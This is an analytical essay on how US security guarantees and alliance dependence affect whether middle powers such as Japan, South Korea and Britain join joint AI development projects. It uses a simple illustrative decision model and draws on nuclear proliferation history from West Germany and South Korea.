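# How security guarantees and alliances shape middle powers' participation in joint AI development

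## Middle powers, security guarantees and joint AI projects

In a joint AI project, several states pool money, computing power or talent to develop AI systems. Governments outside the United States and China have taken up the idea because firms in those two countries build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many of the states with the most to contribute, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, also rely on the United States for their defence. These governments have to consider both whether a joint project would work and how it would affect their alliance with the United States.

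### Middle powers and their protectors

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) lists the usual criteria as material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, and whether a state's diplomats call it a middle power. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, for advanced economies outside the two countries that host the frontier developers. The paper applies this narrower meaning by counting a jurisdiction as a middle power if no developer headquartered there has trained a frontier model, using the threshold of 10^26 computing operations from a Californian law. France and Canada come closest to being excluded because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release their own models, but outside estimates put both firms'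 models below that threshold.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, prefer the term "bridge powers" for countries that have their own researchers, data and chips but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. In the context of joint AI development, a middle power is therefore a state with significant economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI by itself.

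A protector is the major power that a state relies on for its defence. For most rich middle powers, that is the United States. The protector gives the state a security guarantee, which is a promise by one state to help defend another. These guarantees vary greatly in strength.

Mutual defence treaties are the firmest security guarantees. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding text of 1949, the members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but each ally takes only "such action as it deems necessary", which may not include sending troops. The US treaties with South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960) commit each side to act against a common danger under its own constitutional procedures. In the Japanese treaty, the United States undertakes to defend territory under Japanese administration, and Japan provides bases in return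 but has no matching duty to defend American soil. Much of these treaties' credibility comes from outside their text, from the American troops on allied territory and from extended deterrence, the use of one's own forces, including nuclear ones, to deter attacks on an ally.

Other states have a looser pledge. In September 2025 President Trump signed an executive order under which the United States regards an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. The Senate never voted on the pledge, and a later president could revoke it alone.

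India has no security guarantee from another country. It has its own nuclear weapons, buys arms from Russia, France and the United States, and has long declined to join military alliances. The United States can refuse to sell India chips or raise tariffs on Indian goods, but it has no defence guarantee to withdraw.

### What counts as joint development

Most of what governments announce as AI cooperation involves no joint development. In the most common arrangement, a state or its firms pay for access to a closed model, which runs on the developer's servers, or download an open model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and adapt. Abecassis and colleagues rate imported closed models as cheap to start with but vulnerable to the supplier cutting off access. Open models reduce that risk but don't eliminate it, and they lag behind the most advanced models.

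Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging among suppliers. Alignment, as Chatham House defines it, is close to the opposite of a joint project among middle powers, because the state commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, lower costs and security.

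Hosting data centres is another separate activity. The chips are on the host's land and use its electricity, but a foreign company may own them and decide who uses them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, finds that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud services becomes exposed to another layer of American technology instead.

Joint testing also differs from joint development. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science work together on ways to evaluate models, including models that none of them built. Some partners also share the work of running a model. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan (2025) describe an international coalition of AI labs and cloud providers that pooled computing power to serve Apertus, an open model that the Swiss had already built.

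National programmes pool resources within one country. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects training models below the frontier from scratch. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Japan's Noetra initiative has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, but no other government is a partner.

A summit in Paris in December 2026 included several of these. Eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, presented plans for computing capacity, chip design centres and industrial models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Seven states also launched the European Future AI Initiative, a shared non-profit laboratory described in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Of these, only the laboratory is a joint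 project among states. A workable test for such a project is whether several governments help make the system and share control over how it develops.

### The distance to the frontier

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, is the easiest part of the gap to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5% in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also uses a figure of roughly 5% for Europe today and projects only a slightly higher share in 2031 on current plans.

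The Chinese figure depends heavily on how it is measured. Europe 2031 gives about 11% by electrical power but only about 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Abecassis and colleagues, writing a year earlier, used 15%. In all of these estimates, the United States is far ahead and Europe is in single digits.

Comparing countries still overstates the middle powers' position, because a frontier model comes from one developer that directs a large stock of chips towards one goal. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Europe 2031 projects that all of Europe's AI data centres will reach around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026. That would put Europe about a year behind OpenAI, with its chips divided among many owners.

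The same gap appears in spending. Brookings estimates that five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The European Commission's tender for large AI data centres, which opened in July 2026, offers up to €10 billion in public funds. The computing power needed to keep up is also rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

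The costs of AI make this very hard for one middle power but, at least in theory, easier for several together. Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion, while inference, or running the finished model, costs more with every user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay that summarises the blueprint's case, likens training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and each pay for their own inference.

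### Two estimates of what pooling would take

Abecassis and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, made the fullest case that a joint AI project among middle powers would work. In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, they project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A group of middle powers could keep paying these costs, though no single one could.

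They argue that much of the hardware is already on its way. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 specialised chips, and they expected five European "gigafactories" to deliver more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, and think a well-funded project with an ethical mission could "call home" many of them. Members could also share the cost of the expert-labelled data that AI companies now buy privately.

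Some of this is now out of date. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that no construction had begun on the gigafactories, and they estimate that most countries need two to three years to take a large data centre from approval to running chips. The tender has been open only since July, so 2027 looks unachievable. The talent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes people who left for American laboratories years ago. Citations also give little indication of whether someone has ever managed a very large training run.

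*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) puts the cost of the same ambition much higher, at about $500 billion over four years for roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centre power. Its separate items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the essay in June, days after a US export-control order had led Anthropic to suspend its leading model. Until then he had mainly recommended that middle powers compete at adopting AI in their governments and economies, as in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published in February.

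| What the money buys, in Leicht's estimate | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| About 3,000 staff, including payment for shares they give up | 65 |
| Teams and assets of existing firms such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned compute until the new clusters run | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
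| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht calls these figures informed guesses that could be off by a lot, and trusts only their order of magnitude. He told Tom Reed (2026) in an interview that he expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it would already be near $600 billion.

The $20.6 billion and $300 billion estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of one cluster and one training run, and note that a leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year. Leicht estimates the cost of a whole programme, including failed experiments, further training after the main run and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's coding.

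The accounting reflects a dispute about whether ingenuity can replace scale. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and want the partnership to bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. Leicht answers that the widely cited low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, and that if a better method exists, a rival with far more chips will probably find it first. OpenAI's compute figures support his view. The company used about half of its compute, roughly one gigawatt, for research and development in 2025. If its total compute kept tripling each year, it would pass Leicht's estimate of 5 to 6 gigawatts around the end of 2026, so that estimate may well be too low.

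Abecassis and colleagues and Leicht also disagree about the value of a project that narrowly falls short. Both reject a deliberate strategy of following a few months behind. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that the investment is "not all-or-nothing", since even a project that fell short would leave trained people, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks such a project would fail at the one thing that could justify the expense. If Washington withholds the best models, a follower can no longer see what it is meant to copy, and if Washington allows their sale, importing them is cheaper.

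That dilemma seems too simple. Access can also be partial or intermittent, and a country's own somewhat weaker model would be useful during an interruption of a few weeks. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues for a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier for a different reason, which is that it would keep the market competitive.

The most important disagreement for allies is about the United States. The blueprint assumes continued access to advanced chips and acknowledges in a note that American companies sell most of them. Leicht expects Washington to resist through chip exports, trade and security cooperation. He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American firms need, which he admits is a very risky bet.

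Leicht also doubts that every capable state would join. He sees the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely core, and thinks Japan, South Korea and Britain would probably not join reliably, given their relations with Washington and their need for security guarantees. Having a guarantee does not by itself explain this division, because Canada and most EU members are American allies through NATO, and Australia has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951. If Leicht has sorted them correctly, the two groups differ in how much they need the American guarantee and how much they still trust it.

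## How a protected state weighs joining

A state that relies on the United States for both defence and AI can't easily guard against losing one without risking the other. Theories of alliances, mostly written long before modern AI, explain what such a state fears and what it gives up for protection.

### Fears and payments in an unequal alliance

Allies worry about two opposite dangers. Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, called them abandonment, when a partner fails to give promised help, and entrapment, when a partner drags its ally into a conflict in which the ally has little stake, crediting both terms to Michael Mandelbaum. Guarding against one danger tends to increase the other. An ally that backs its partner firmly is less likely to be abandoned, but its support encourages the partner to take a harder line with rivals, which raises the risk of entrapment.

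A state that joins an AI project Washington opposes risks abandonment. A state that relies on American AI and accepts American rules about whom to trade with risks entrapment in the contest between the United States and China. Chinese retaliation can be damaging. According to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*, China restricted sales of critical minerals to Japan after the prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would imperil Japan's security.

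Snyder noticed that a vague commitment gives a protector more bargaining power than a firm one, because its ally is uncertain of support. Yet he thought abandonment was a mild worry in Cold War Europe. The United States wanted to contain the Soviet Union in any case, so European governments could quarrel with Washington without much danger of losing its protection. This reasoning holds only while the protector is determined to contain the rival its allies fear. Allies today have more reason to worry than European governments did then. In October 2026 Hindustan Times described an American president who had a truce with China, was holding up arms sales to Taiwan and was threatening to cut military aid to Ukraine.

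James Morrow argued in 1991 that in an unequal alliance, the stronger state provides security and the weaker one gives up autonomy, meaning the freedom to pursue changes it wants in the world. The weaker state might host military bases or give its protector influence over its foreign and domestic policy. Morrow tested the idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected unequal alliances to outlast equal ones because the weaker state's concessions don't depend on its military strength, so its rise or decline need not upset the bargain. By the same reasoning, a protected state might stay out of an AI project its protector dislikes, as one more concession in return for security.

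Japan's case is more complicated. Isao Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* points out that besides conceding autonomy, Japan contributes security to the alliance through higher military spending and a widening list of situations in which its forces would help American ones. Morrow predicted that an ally would demand more autonomy as its military power grew, but Japan has not. The area of American bases there hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Miyaoka suggests this is partly because the bases also serve Japan, whose government sees the troops as a tripwire that would bring the United States into a war.

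Japan's growing technical strength is therefore a poor guide to whether it would join an independent AI project. But because of the same bases, Washington would harm its own interests if it punished Japan by withdrawing US protection.

### Leicht's prediction about Japan, South Korea and Britain

Leicht in effect applies Morrow's exchange to AI. He doubts that Japan, South Korea and Britain would reliably join, partly because they need security guarantees. He adds that domestic politics could change this, and that relations with Washington can sour quickly, as Canada's did.

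In his interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, he gave different reasons. He said the three governments still felt fairly good about their bilateral ties, and the European Union had repeatedly failed to build what it announced. The first reason is confidence that American AI will remain available and the second is doubt that the project would work, so neither concerns defence.

If the three stay out because they trust the supply of American AI, another interruption like the one in June 2026 should change their minds. It may change very little if they stay out because they can't risk losing American protection.

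The need for protection seems to weigh heavily in Japan. Hindustan Times reports a view in Tokyo that only America can deter China. It also quotes a senior European as saying that Canada can confront the United States in a way that Europeans cannot, because deterring Russia is less urgent for Canada. That would explain why Leicht lists Canada as a likely member, but it is a reason to doubt his inclusion of the European Union. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and rely heavily on American forces. If the need for protection were decisive, they would be as reluctant to join as Japan.

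The defence explanation fits Britain least well, because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and no hostile great power on its border. Leicht thinks Britain is the ally most likely to meet American standards on security and alignment, and so to be offered data centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls. Britain seems more likely to join in the hope of such an offer than out of fear of losing NATO's protection.

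Support for American initiatives doesn't settle whether a protected state will join either. In November 2026 Japan, South Korea and Britain signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI technology and its supply chains, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Australia, which Leicht expects to be in the core of a joint project, also signed, and an American official expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to follow within days.

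### A simple model of the choice

The inequality below helps to separate these motives. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published model or a forecast. A state joins if

(1 − r) × p × V > c + d × S

where

- r is the chance that the protector keeps supplying its AI
- p is the chance that the joint project succeeds
- V is the value of access to frontier AI
- c is the cost of taking part
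- d is the chance of losing the security guarantee by joining
- S is the value of that guarantee.

The left side is what the state can expect to gain. If the protector keeps supplying its AI, the state has frontier access anyway and the project adds nothing. The supply stops with probability 1 − r, and the project is then worth V to the state if it has succeeded, which has probability p. The right side is what the state can expect to lose. It loses c whatever happens, and with probability d it also loses something worth S. The model assumes that joining does not affect r and that r and p are independent.

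Suppose that V is 100, c is 2 and d is 0.05.

| Situation | r | p | S | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI supply, moderate threat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 | 7 | Stay out |
| Unreliable AI supply, moderate threat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100 | 12 | 7 | Join |
| Unreliable AI supply, grave threat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 300 | 12 | 17 | Stay out |
| Unreliable AI supply, moderate threat, other states hold back | 0.6 | 0.05 | 100 | 2 | 7 | Stay out |

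The moderately threatened state joins once r drops below about 0.77. The gravely threatened state joins only once r drops below about 0.43, so it stays out even when it thinks the protector has a 50% chance of cutting it off. Leicht's two sets of reasons correspond to different rows. Governments that feel good about their ties with Washington are in the first row, and governments that can't do without American protection are in the third.

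A small change in d can change whether a state under grave threat joins. If joining carried a 3% risk of losing the guarantee instead of 5%, the expected loss would fall from 17 to 11 and the state would join. Washington could therefore deter such a state without an explicit threat, as long as it left the state unsure whether joining would end the guarantee.

The size of d is a matter of judgement. Brookings expects that Washington could use security relationships to discourage states from joining a joint effort. It also discusses a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter would tell partners that they can't combine membership of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. As Brookings describes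 it, the draft sets conditions on a supply-chain partnership, not on defence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht warned that Washington could retaliate against Europe's security, and gave intelligence sharing and Ukraine as examples. Washington could reduce intelligence sharing or support for Ukraine without leaving a treaty, so a state risks losing part of its protection even if it is unlikely to lose all of it.

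### Why each state waits for the others

The chance of success, p, depends on who else joins. If p is 0.3 when the other capable states take part and 0.05 when they hold back, the moderately threatened state with an unreliable supplier gains 12 in the first case and 2 in the second, and loses 7 in both. Joining first on its own would be a mistake even if the state were certain to lose access to American AI, because it would then gain only 5.

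Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts. No state wants to leave if all the others have joined, or to join if none of them have. Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects the others to do. With the numbers above, the state joins only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that the others will. Jervis (1978) argued more generally in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that states are more likely to cooperate when each expects the other to do so, when a state loses little if the other lets it down, and when the gains from cooperating are large.

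The gravely threatened state would join only if p were above 0.425, so it would stay out even if it knew that everyone else was joining. Its absence would harm the others. South Korea makes advanced memory for AI chips and Japan makes equipment for producing chips, and without them a coalition would have less money and less to bargain with. If their absence cut p from 0.3 to 0.15, the moderately threatened state would gain only 6 from joining and would stay out too. A few states' dependence on American protection could therefore defeat a project that most of the others would have joined.

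A larger coalition could also make joining less risky, because Washington would find it harder to punish ten allies than one. If this cut d from 0.05 to 0.03, even the gravely threatened state would join. By that reasoning, Japan and South Korea might join late rather than never, which is roughly what Leicht hopes. He wants to begin with the committed states and leave an invitation open for the others, because recruiting half-hearted members and then losing them would be worse than starting without them.

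If outsiders could buy the finished model on the same terms as members, each state would prefer to let the others pay, even if it was sure they would go ahead. Leicht would therefore give countries that only contribute money guaranteed access one tier below that of members, without full voting rights.

### When frontier access is worth most

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment say that the right strategy for a middle power depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and on the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of cheaper ones, including open-source models. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

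The premium affects V most directly. When cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, a state that loses American AI loses little. If V is 20 instead of 100, the supplier is unreliable and the chance of success is 30%, the gain is 2.4, which is barely more than the cost of taking part and too little for any state to risk its security guarantee.

Leicht said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a lead of a few months means little while factories need two years to turn a discovery into a product. As AI speeds up research and manufacturing, he expects each early gain to feed into the next, making the same lead a substantial advantage.

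V is therefore largest in Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the premium is large. In this scenario, Winter-Levy and colleagues imagine one company or a small group building systems that others can't easily copy. Huge amounts of compute drive the improvements, and the leading laboratories stop rivals from training cheaper models on their models' outputs. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access, so r falls as V rises.

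These same conditions also make a joint project less likely to succeed. If V triples to 300 while p drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected gain doesn't change. But p could fall further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that if AI systems can speed up their own development, the followers will never catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. With p at 0.01 and r at 0.6, V would have to exceed 1,750 for even a moderately threatened state to join.

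Perhaps for that reason, Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best bet for some middle powers in Chokepoint World is a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Forethought, a research organisation, likewise advises middle powers to demand continued access to frontier AI in return for the help the United States needs to beat China. Both strategies raise r without affecting the security guarantee, so they appeal to a state under grave threat. Forethought admits that the hard part is making sure middle powers receive the reward.

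Under the inequality, a joint project has its best chance when the premium is large but progress is slow. States without access to the best models would still lose a lot, and a new developer would have time to catch up with the frontier.

### Where the model is too simple

Joining would probably change r. Washington might restrict its AI exports to members of a rival project, or offer a wavering government better access if it stayed out. By joining, the moderately threatened state in the second row of the table raises its chance of having frontier AI from either source from 60% to 72%. If Washington responded by cutting r from 0.6 to 0.5, that chance would be only 65%, too small an improvement to justify joining. An American offer that raised r to 0.9 would also keep the state out. Some governments may therefore talk about joining mainly to obtain such an offer.

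The assumption that r and p are independent is also doubtful, since the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government that restricts exports of frontier models would freely sell chips to a project trying to reproduce them, although he thinks Nvidia's wish for many customers might help. The chance of success that matters to the state is the chance after the protector has cut it off. Suppose the project has a 40% chance if American supplies continue and a 15% chance if they stop. With r at 0.6, the overall chance is still 30%, but the expected gain is 6, so the state stays out.

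Other omissions make joining look worse than it is. The model gives the project no value while American AI remains available, yet dependence can harm a state even without a cut-off. Abecassis and colleagues list data theft, selectively withheld capabilities and poor terms of trade among the possible harms from a supplier. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says that Washington has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. If having its own AI model were worth about 15 to a state while imports continued, even the state with a reliable supplier in the first row would join. The model also ignores entrapment, which is a drawback of staying out.

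Domestic politics is missing too. Snyder deliberately left it out, apart from one footnote, and treated each state as a single rational actor. Morrow brought it back in *Arms versus allies*, where he argued that both ways of gaining security provoke opposition at home. Building weapons takes money from other uses, and keeping an ally means giving up interests that conflict with the ally's. Middle powers face a similar choice over AI, because a joint project costs money and relying on American models may require concessions. In Leicht's view, recorded by 80,000 Hours, probably no treasury would now happily buy its share of the project, because it would have no business case and would face pressure from voters and Washington. In the model, raising c from 2 to 8 keeps the state in the second row from joining. Resentment of the protector could have the opposite effect by making it unpopular to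 stay out.

The most important omission is that the guarantee may lose credibility. The same government supplies both the AI and the protection, so an ally that stops trusting one may stop trusting the other. If the gravely threatened state comes to think the United States would defend it only half the time, the guarantee is worth 150 to it instead of 300. The expected loss falls from 17 to 9.5, and the state joins. Leicht's prediction about Japan and South Korea would then fail just when American AI became unreliable.

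Doubt can also make an ally more obedient. Before 1914, according to Snyder, France depended on Russia more than Russia depended on France, and it tightened the alliance by increasing its own commitment. Such an ally may conclude that any disloyalty would lead its protector to abandon it. If d doubles to 0.1 as the value of the guarantee halves, the expected loss is 17 again and the state stays out. The outcome depends on whether the ally thinks its behaviour still influences the protector. A government that expects to be abandoned anyway has little to lose by joining. If only America can deter China, as people in Tokyo told Hindustan Times, Japan has good reason to try staying loyal first.

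## What nuclear history shows about guarantees and independent programmes

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of protected states deciding whether to build a strategic technology themselves. About thirty states have at least considered building them since 1945, and *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) counts more than half of these as aligned with the United States. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes Washington's usual bargain as strong protection in exchange for a promise to renounce nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about whether most allies kept to that bargain because of the protection itself or because they feared losing it.

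### Counting guarantees and bomb programmes

Statistical studies of proliferation usually sort states, year by year, into four stages: no interest, exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and having one. Researchers then check whether states with a powerful protector move up the stages less often than similar states without one.

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that guarantees "significantly reduce" recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. In statistics, "significantly" means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, whether the reduction is large or small.

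Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) distinguishes between three types of security commitment, namely alliances, foreign nuclear weapons on an ally's soil, and foreign troops. Reiter expects a commitment to weaken a state's motive for building a bomb by easing its fear of abandonment. But a threatened state may turn down some commitments, such as hosting foreign nuclear weapons, for fear of entrapment. According to Lanoszka's summary, Reiter found that stationing troops can strengthen an alliance and curb proliferation.

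Lanoszka cites two less encouraging results. In one study, having a nuclear-armed defender discouraged states from advancing a nuclear programme but made little difference to whether they had one. A stress test of the statistical evidence found only a weak link between alliances and various measures of proliferation.

The standard datasets probably make security guarantees look more effective than they were. According to Lanoszka, they omit efforts by West Germany, Japan and Italy, all American allies, to acquire the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel while avoiding international scrutiny. These countries therefore look like protected states that were never tempted by nuclear weapons.

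### Why protected states differ from the rest

Going by raw counts, guarantees seem to encourage proliferation. Five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Of 27 states under American protection during the Cold War, 12 explored or pursued a bomb.

Comparing protected states with unprotected ones can hide the effect of a guarantee, because protectors tend to cover endangered states, which have the most reason to want a bomb. In a hypothetical world of 40 states, half are endangered. Without a guarantee, an endangered state has a 60% chance of starting a programme and a safe one has a 10% chance. A guarantee halves both figures. If the protector covers 18 endangered states and 2 safe ones, an average of 5.5 of its 20 allies will start programmes, compared with 3 of the 20 unprotected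 states. The protected states are nearly twice as likely to start a programme, even though the guarantee halved the risk for each of them.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing states that face similar threats, but past wars and disputes are only a rough guide to what a government fears. The bias can also run the other way, making guarantees look more effective than they are, because a state determined to have its own bomb may decline a guarantee or be refused one.

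Cause and effect may also be reversed. Phillips's *Securing guarantees* argues that a state's nuclear programme can strengthen a great power's commitment to that state. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser's *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014) uses data from 1945 to 2000 and finds that nuclear powers stationed weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and project force, and that preventing proliferation played little role. That makes it less likely that Washington sent weapons specifically to the allies most tempted to build their own. But a power that stations weapons to protect allies will still favour endangered ones, so the original problem remains.

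### West Germany: reassurance or threat?

West Germany had one of the strongest guarantees the United States has given, a treaty backed by hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on German soil. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. In July 1956, the *New York Times* reported that America's top military officer wanted to cut the US Army by a third. That autumn, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote that American troops would be gone from Germany within three or four years. By December 1957 his government had joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons.

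The three allies in this joint project were all under American protection, and they didn't see the project as a break with the United States. Adenauer kept asking Washington for its most modern weapons while the project ran. American officials knew that the three governments were cooperating but were unsure how far the work involved nuclear weapons. The project ended after about six months because Charles de Gaulle returned to power and wanted a bomb for France alone.

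Washington later proposed its own shared force, the Multilateral Force, which would have placed nuclear missiles under NATO crews of mixed nationality. This would have given West Germany a part in nuclear defence without a national arsenal. Britain wanted to keep its independent force, de Gaulle objected to tying Europe more closely to the United States, and the Soviet Union would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed such sharing. In the end, only West Germany supported the plan. By early 1965 the United States had quietly dropped it. NATO later created a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies without nuclear weapons could discuss nuclear policy but not decide it.

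Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassurance alone would not have led West Germany to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in November 1969. According to the reasoning Miller (2016) sets out in *Article Review 50*, an ally can never be sure that its protector will still be willing to fight for it in twenty years, so it wants a bomb as well as a guarantee. The protector therefore has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally keeps pursuing a bomb, and promise to maintain that protection if the ally stops. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

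Gerzhoy's main evidence is a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a leading figure in the governing Christian Democrats, that a German bomb would tear the alliance apart and expose West Germany to possible destruction. Lanoszka doubts that this threat was decisive. Bonn had already decided against a bomb of its own, and Barzel left the threat out of his written summary for Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His successor, Willy Brandt, signed it within weeks of taking office, largely because he wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc. Jonas Schneider also challenged Gerzhoy's account in a published *Correspondence* with him (2016).

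Lanoszka is more persuasive on the timing, but his own evidence supports part of Gerzhoy's case. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr wrote in 1968 that refusing to sign the treaty would strain relations with "our protector, the United States", and isolate the country from its other allies. Kiesinger conceded in 1969 that in the end nobody could hold out against a superpower. West German leaders weighed the risk to their protection without needing an explicit ultimatum, much as the gravely threatened state does in the decision model. They could still bargain despite their dependence, and before signing they won a fixed term of 25 years for the treaty and inspections by a European agency.

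### South Korea: troop cuts and a secret programme

In August 1969 President Nixon told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, that the United States would not reduce its commitments in the Pacific. Within months Nixon told his national security adviser to halve the American presence in Korea. Park had sent troops to fight in Vietnam, and his government believed that this would keep American forces in Korea. In 1970 Washington announced that it would withdraw a division, cutting its troops there from 61,000 to 40,000. That August Vice President Spiro Agnew said that all American troops would leave Korea within five years.

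That same month, South Korea set up two agencies that went on to study whether to build nuclear weapons, and a weapons programme began in 1972. North Korea had already been attacking the South for years, and had sent a raiding party against Park's residence in 1968. American tactical nuclear weapons also remained in the country, as Jang (2016) points out in *The Evolution of U.S. Extended Deterrence and South Korea’s Nuclear Ambitions*. Neither factor had changed in a way that would explain the programme. Jang traces Park's doubts back through the 1960s, so the troop cut probably confirmed a fear he already had. Lanoszka concedes that he lacks direct evidence tying the cut to the programme, and bases his case on the timing and on Seoul's protests.

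South Korea could not build a bomb without foreign help. It contracted a French company to design a plant to extract plutonium, dealt with a Belgian firm over fuel facilities and sought a Canadian reactor well suited to making plutonium. According to the Korea Economic Institute, France at first saw its sale as a commercial matter.

American officials discovered the programme by the end of 1974 and pressed Seoul and its suppliers to end it. France and the Belgian company eventually withdrew. The Ford administration also threatened to stop the loans that South Korea needed for its next nuclear power station. The threat was serious because the country's dependence on imported energy had risen from less than 10% to more than 50%, and its planned reactors would run on American fuel. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975.

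President Ford had also assured Park that American troops would stay, and his administration offered advanced weapons. According to some later accounts based on interviews, Washington threatened to end the alliance, but Lanoszka found no document that proves this. He puts more trust in a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, whose American counterpart had described his orders to him. The American ambassador was to tell Park that if the programme went ahead, the United States would cut off economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea, which were part of its protection.

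The settlement proved fragile. President Carter took office in 1977 intending to withdraw every American soldier from South Korea, and his administration considered warning Park that building a bomb would end the security relationship. The warning would have carried little weight because Carter was already dismantling much of that relationship. South Korea had opened a new institute for nuclear fuel research just after Carter's election, and its scientists were still breaking international safeguards in the early 1980s, after Carter had dropped the withdrawal. Brown (2025), in *Allied Abandonment and Nuclear Proliferation*, concludes that careless talk of American retrenchment can push allies towards nuclear weapons.

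### The sceptical reading

Lanoszka concludes from these and other cases that alliances are better at keeping states from starting a programme than at stopping one already under way. Once an ally has lost confidence, the protector has to repair the guarantee while punishing the ally, and threatening to leave makes the ally's original fear worse. He thinks economic and technological dependence gives a protector its best leverage, and that this explains why South Korea gave way more easily than West Germany.

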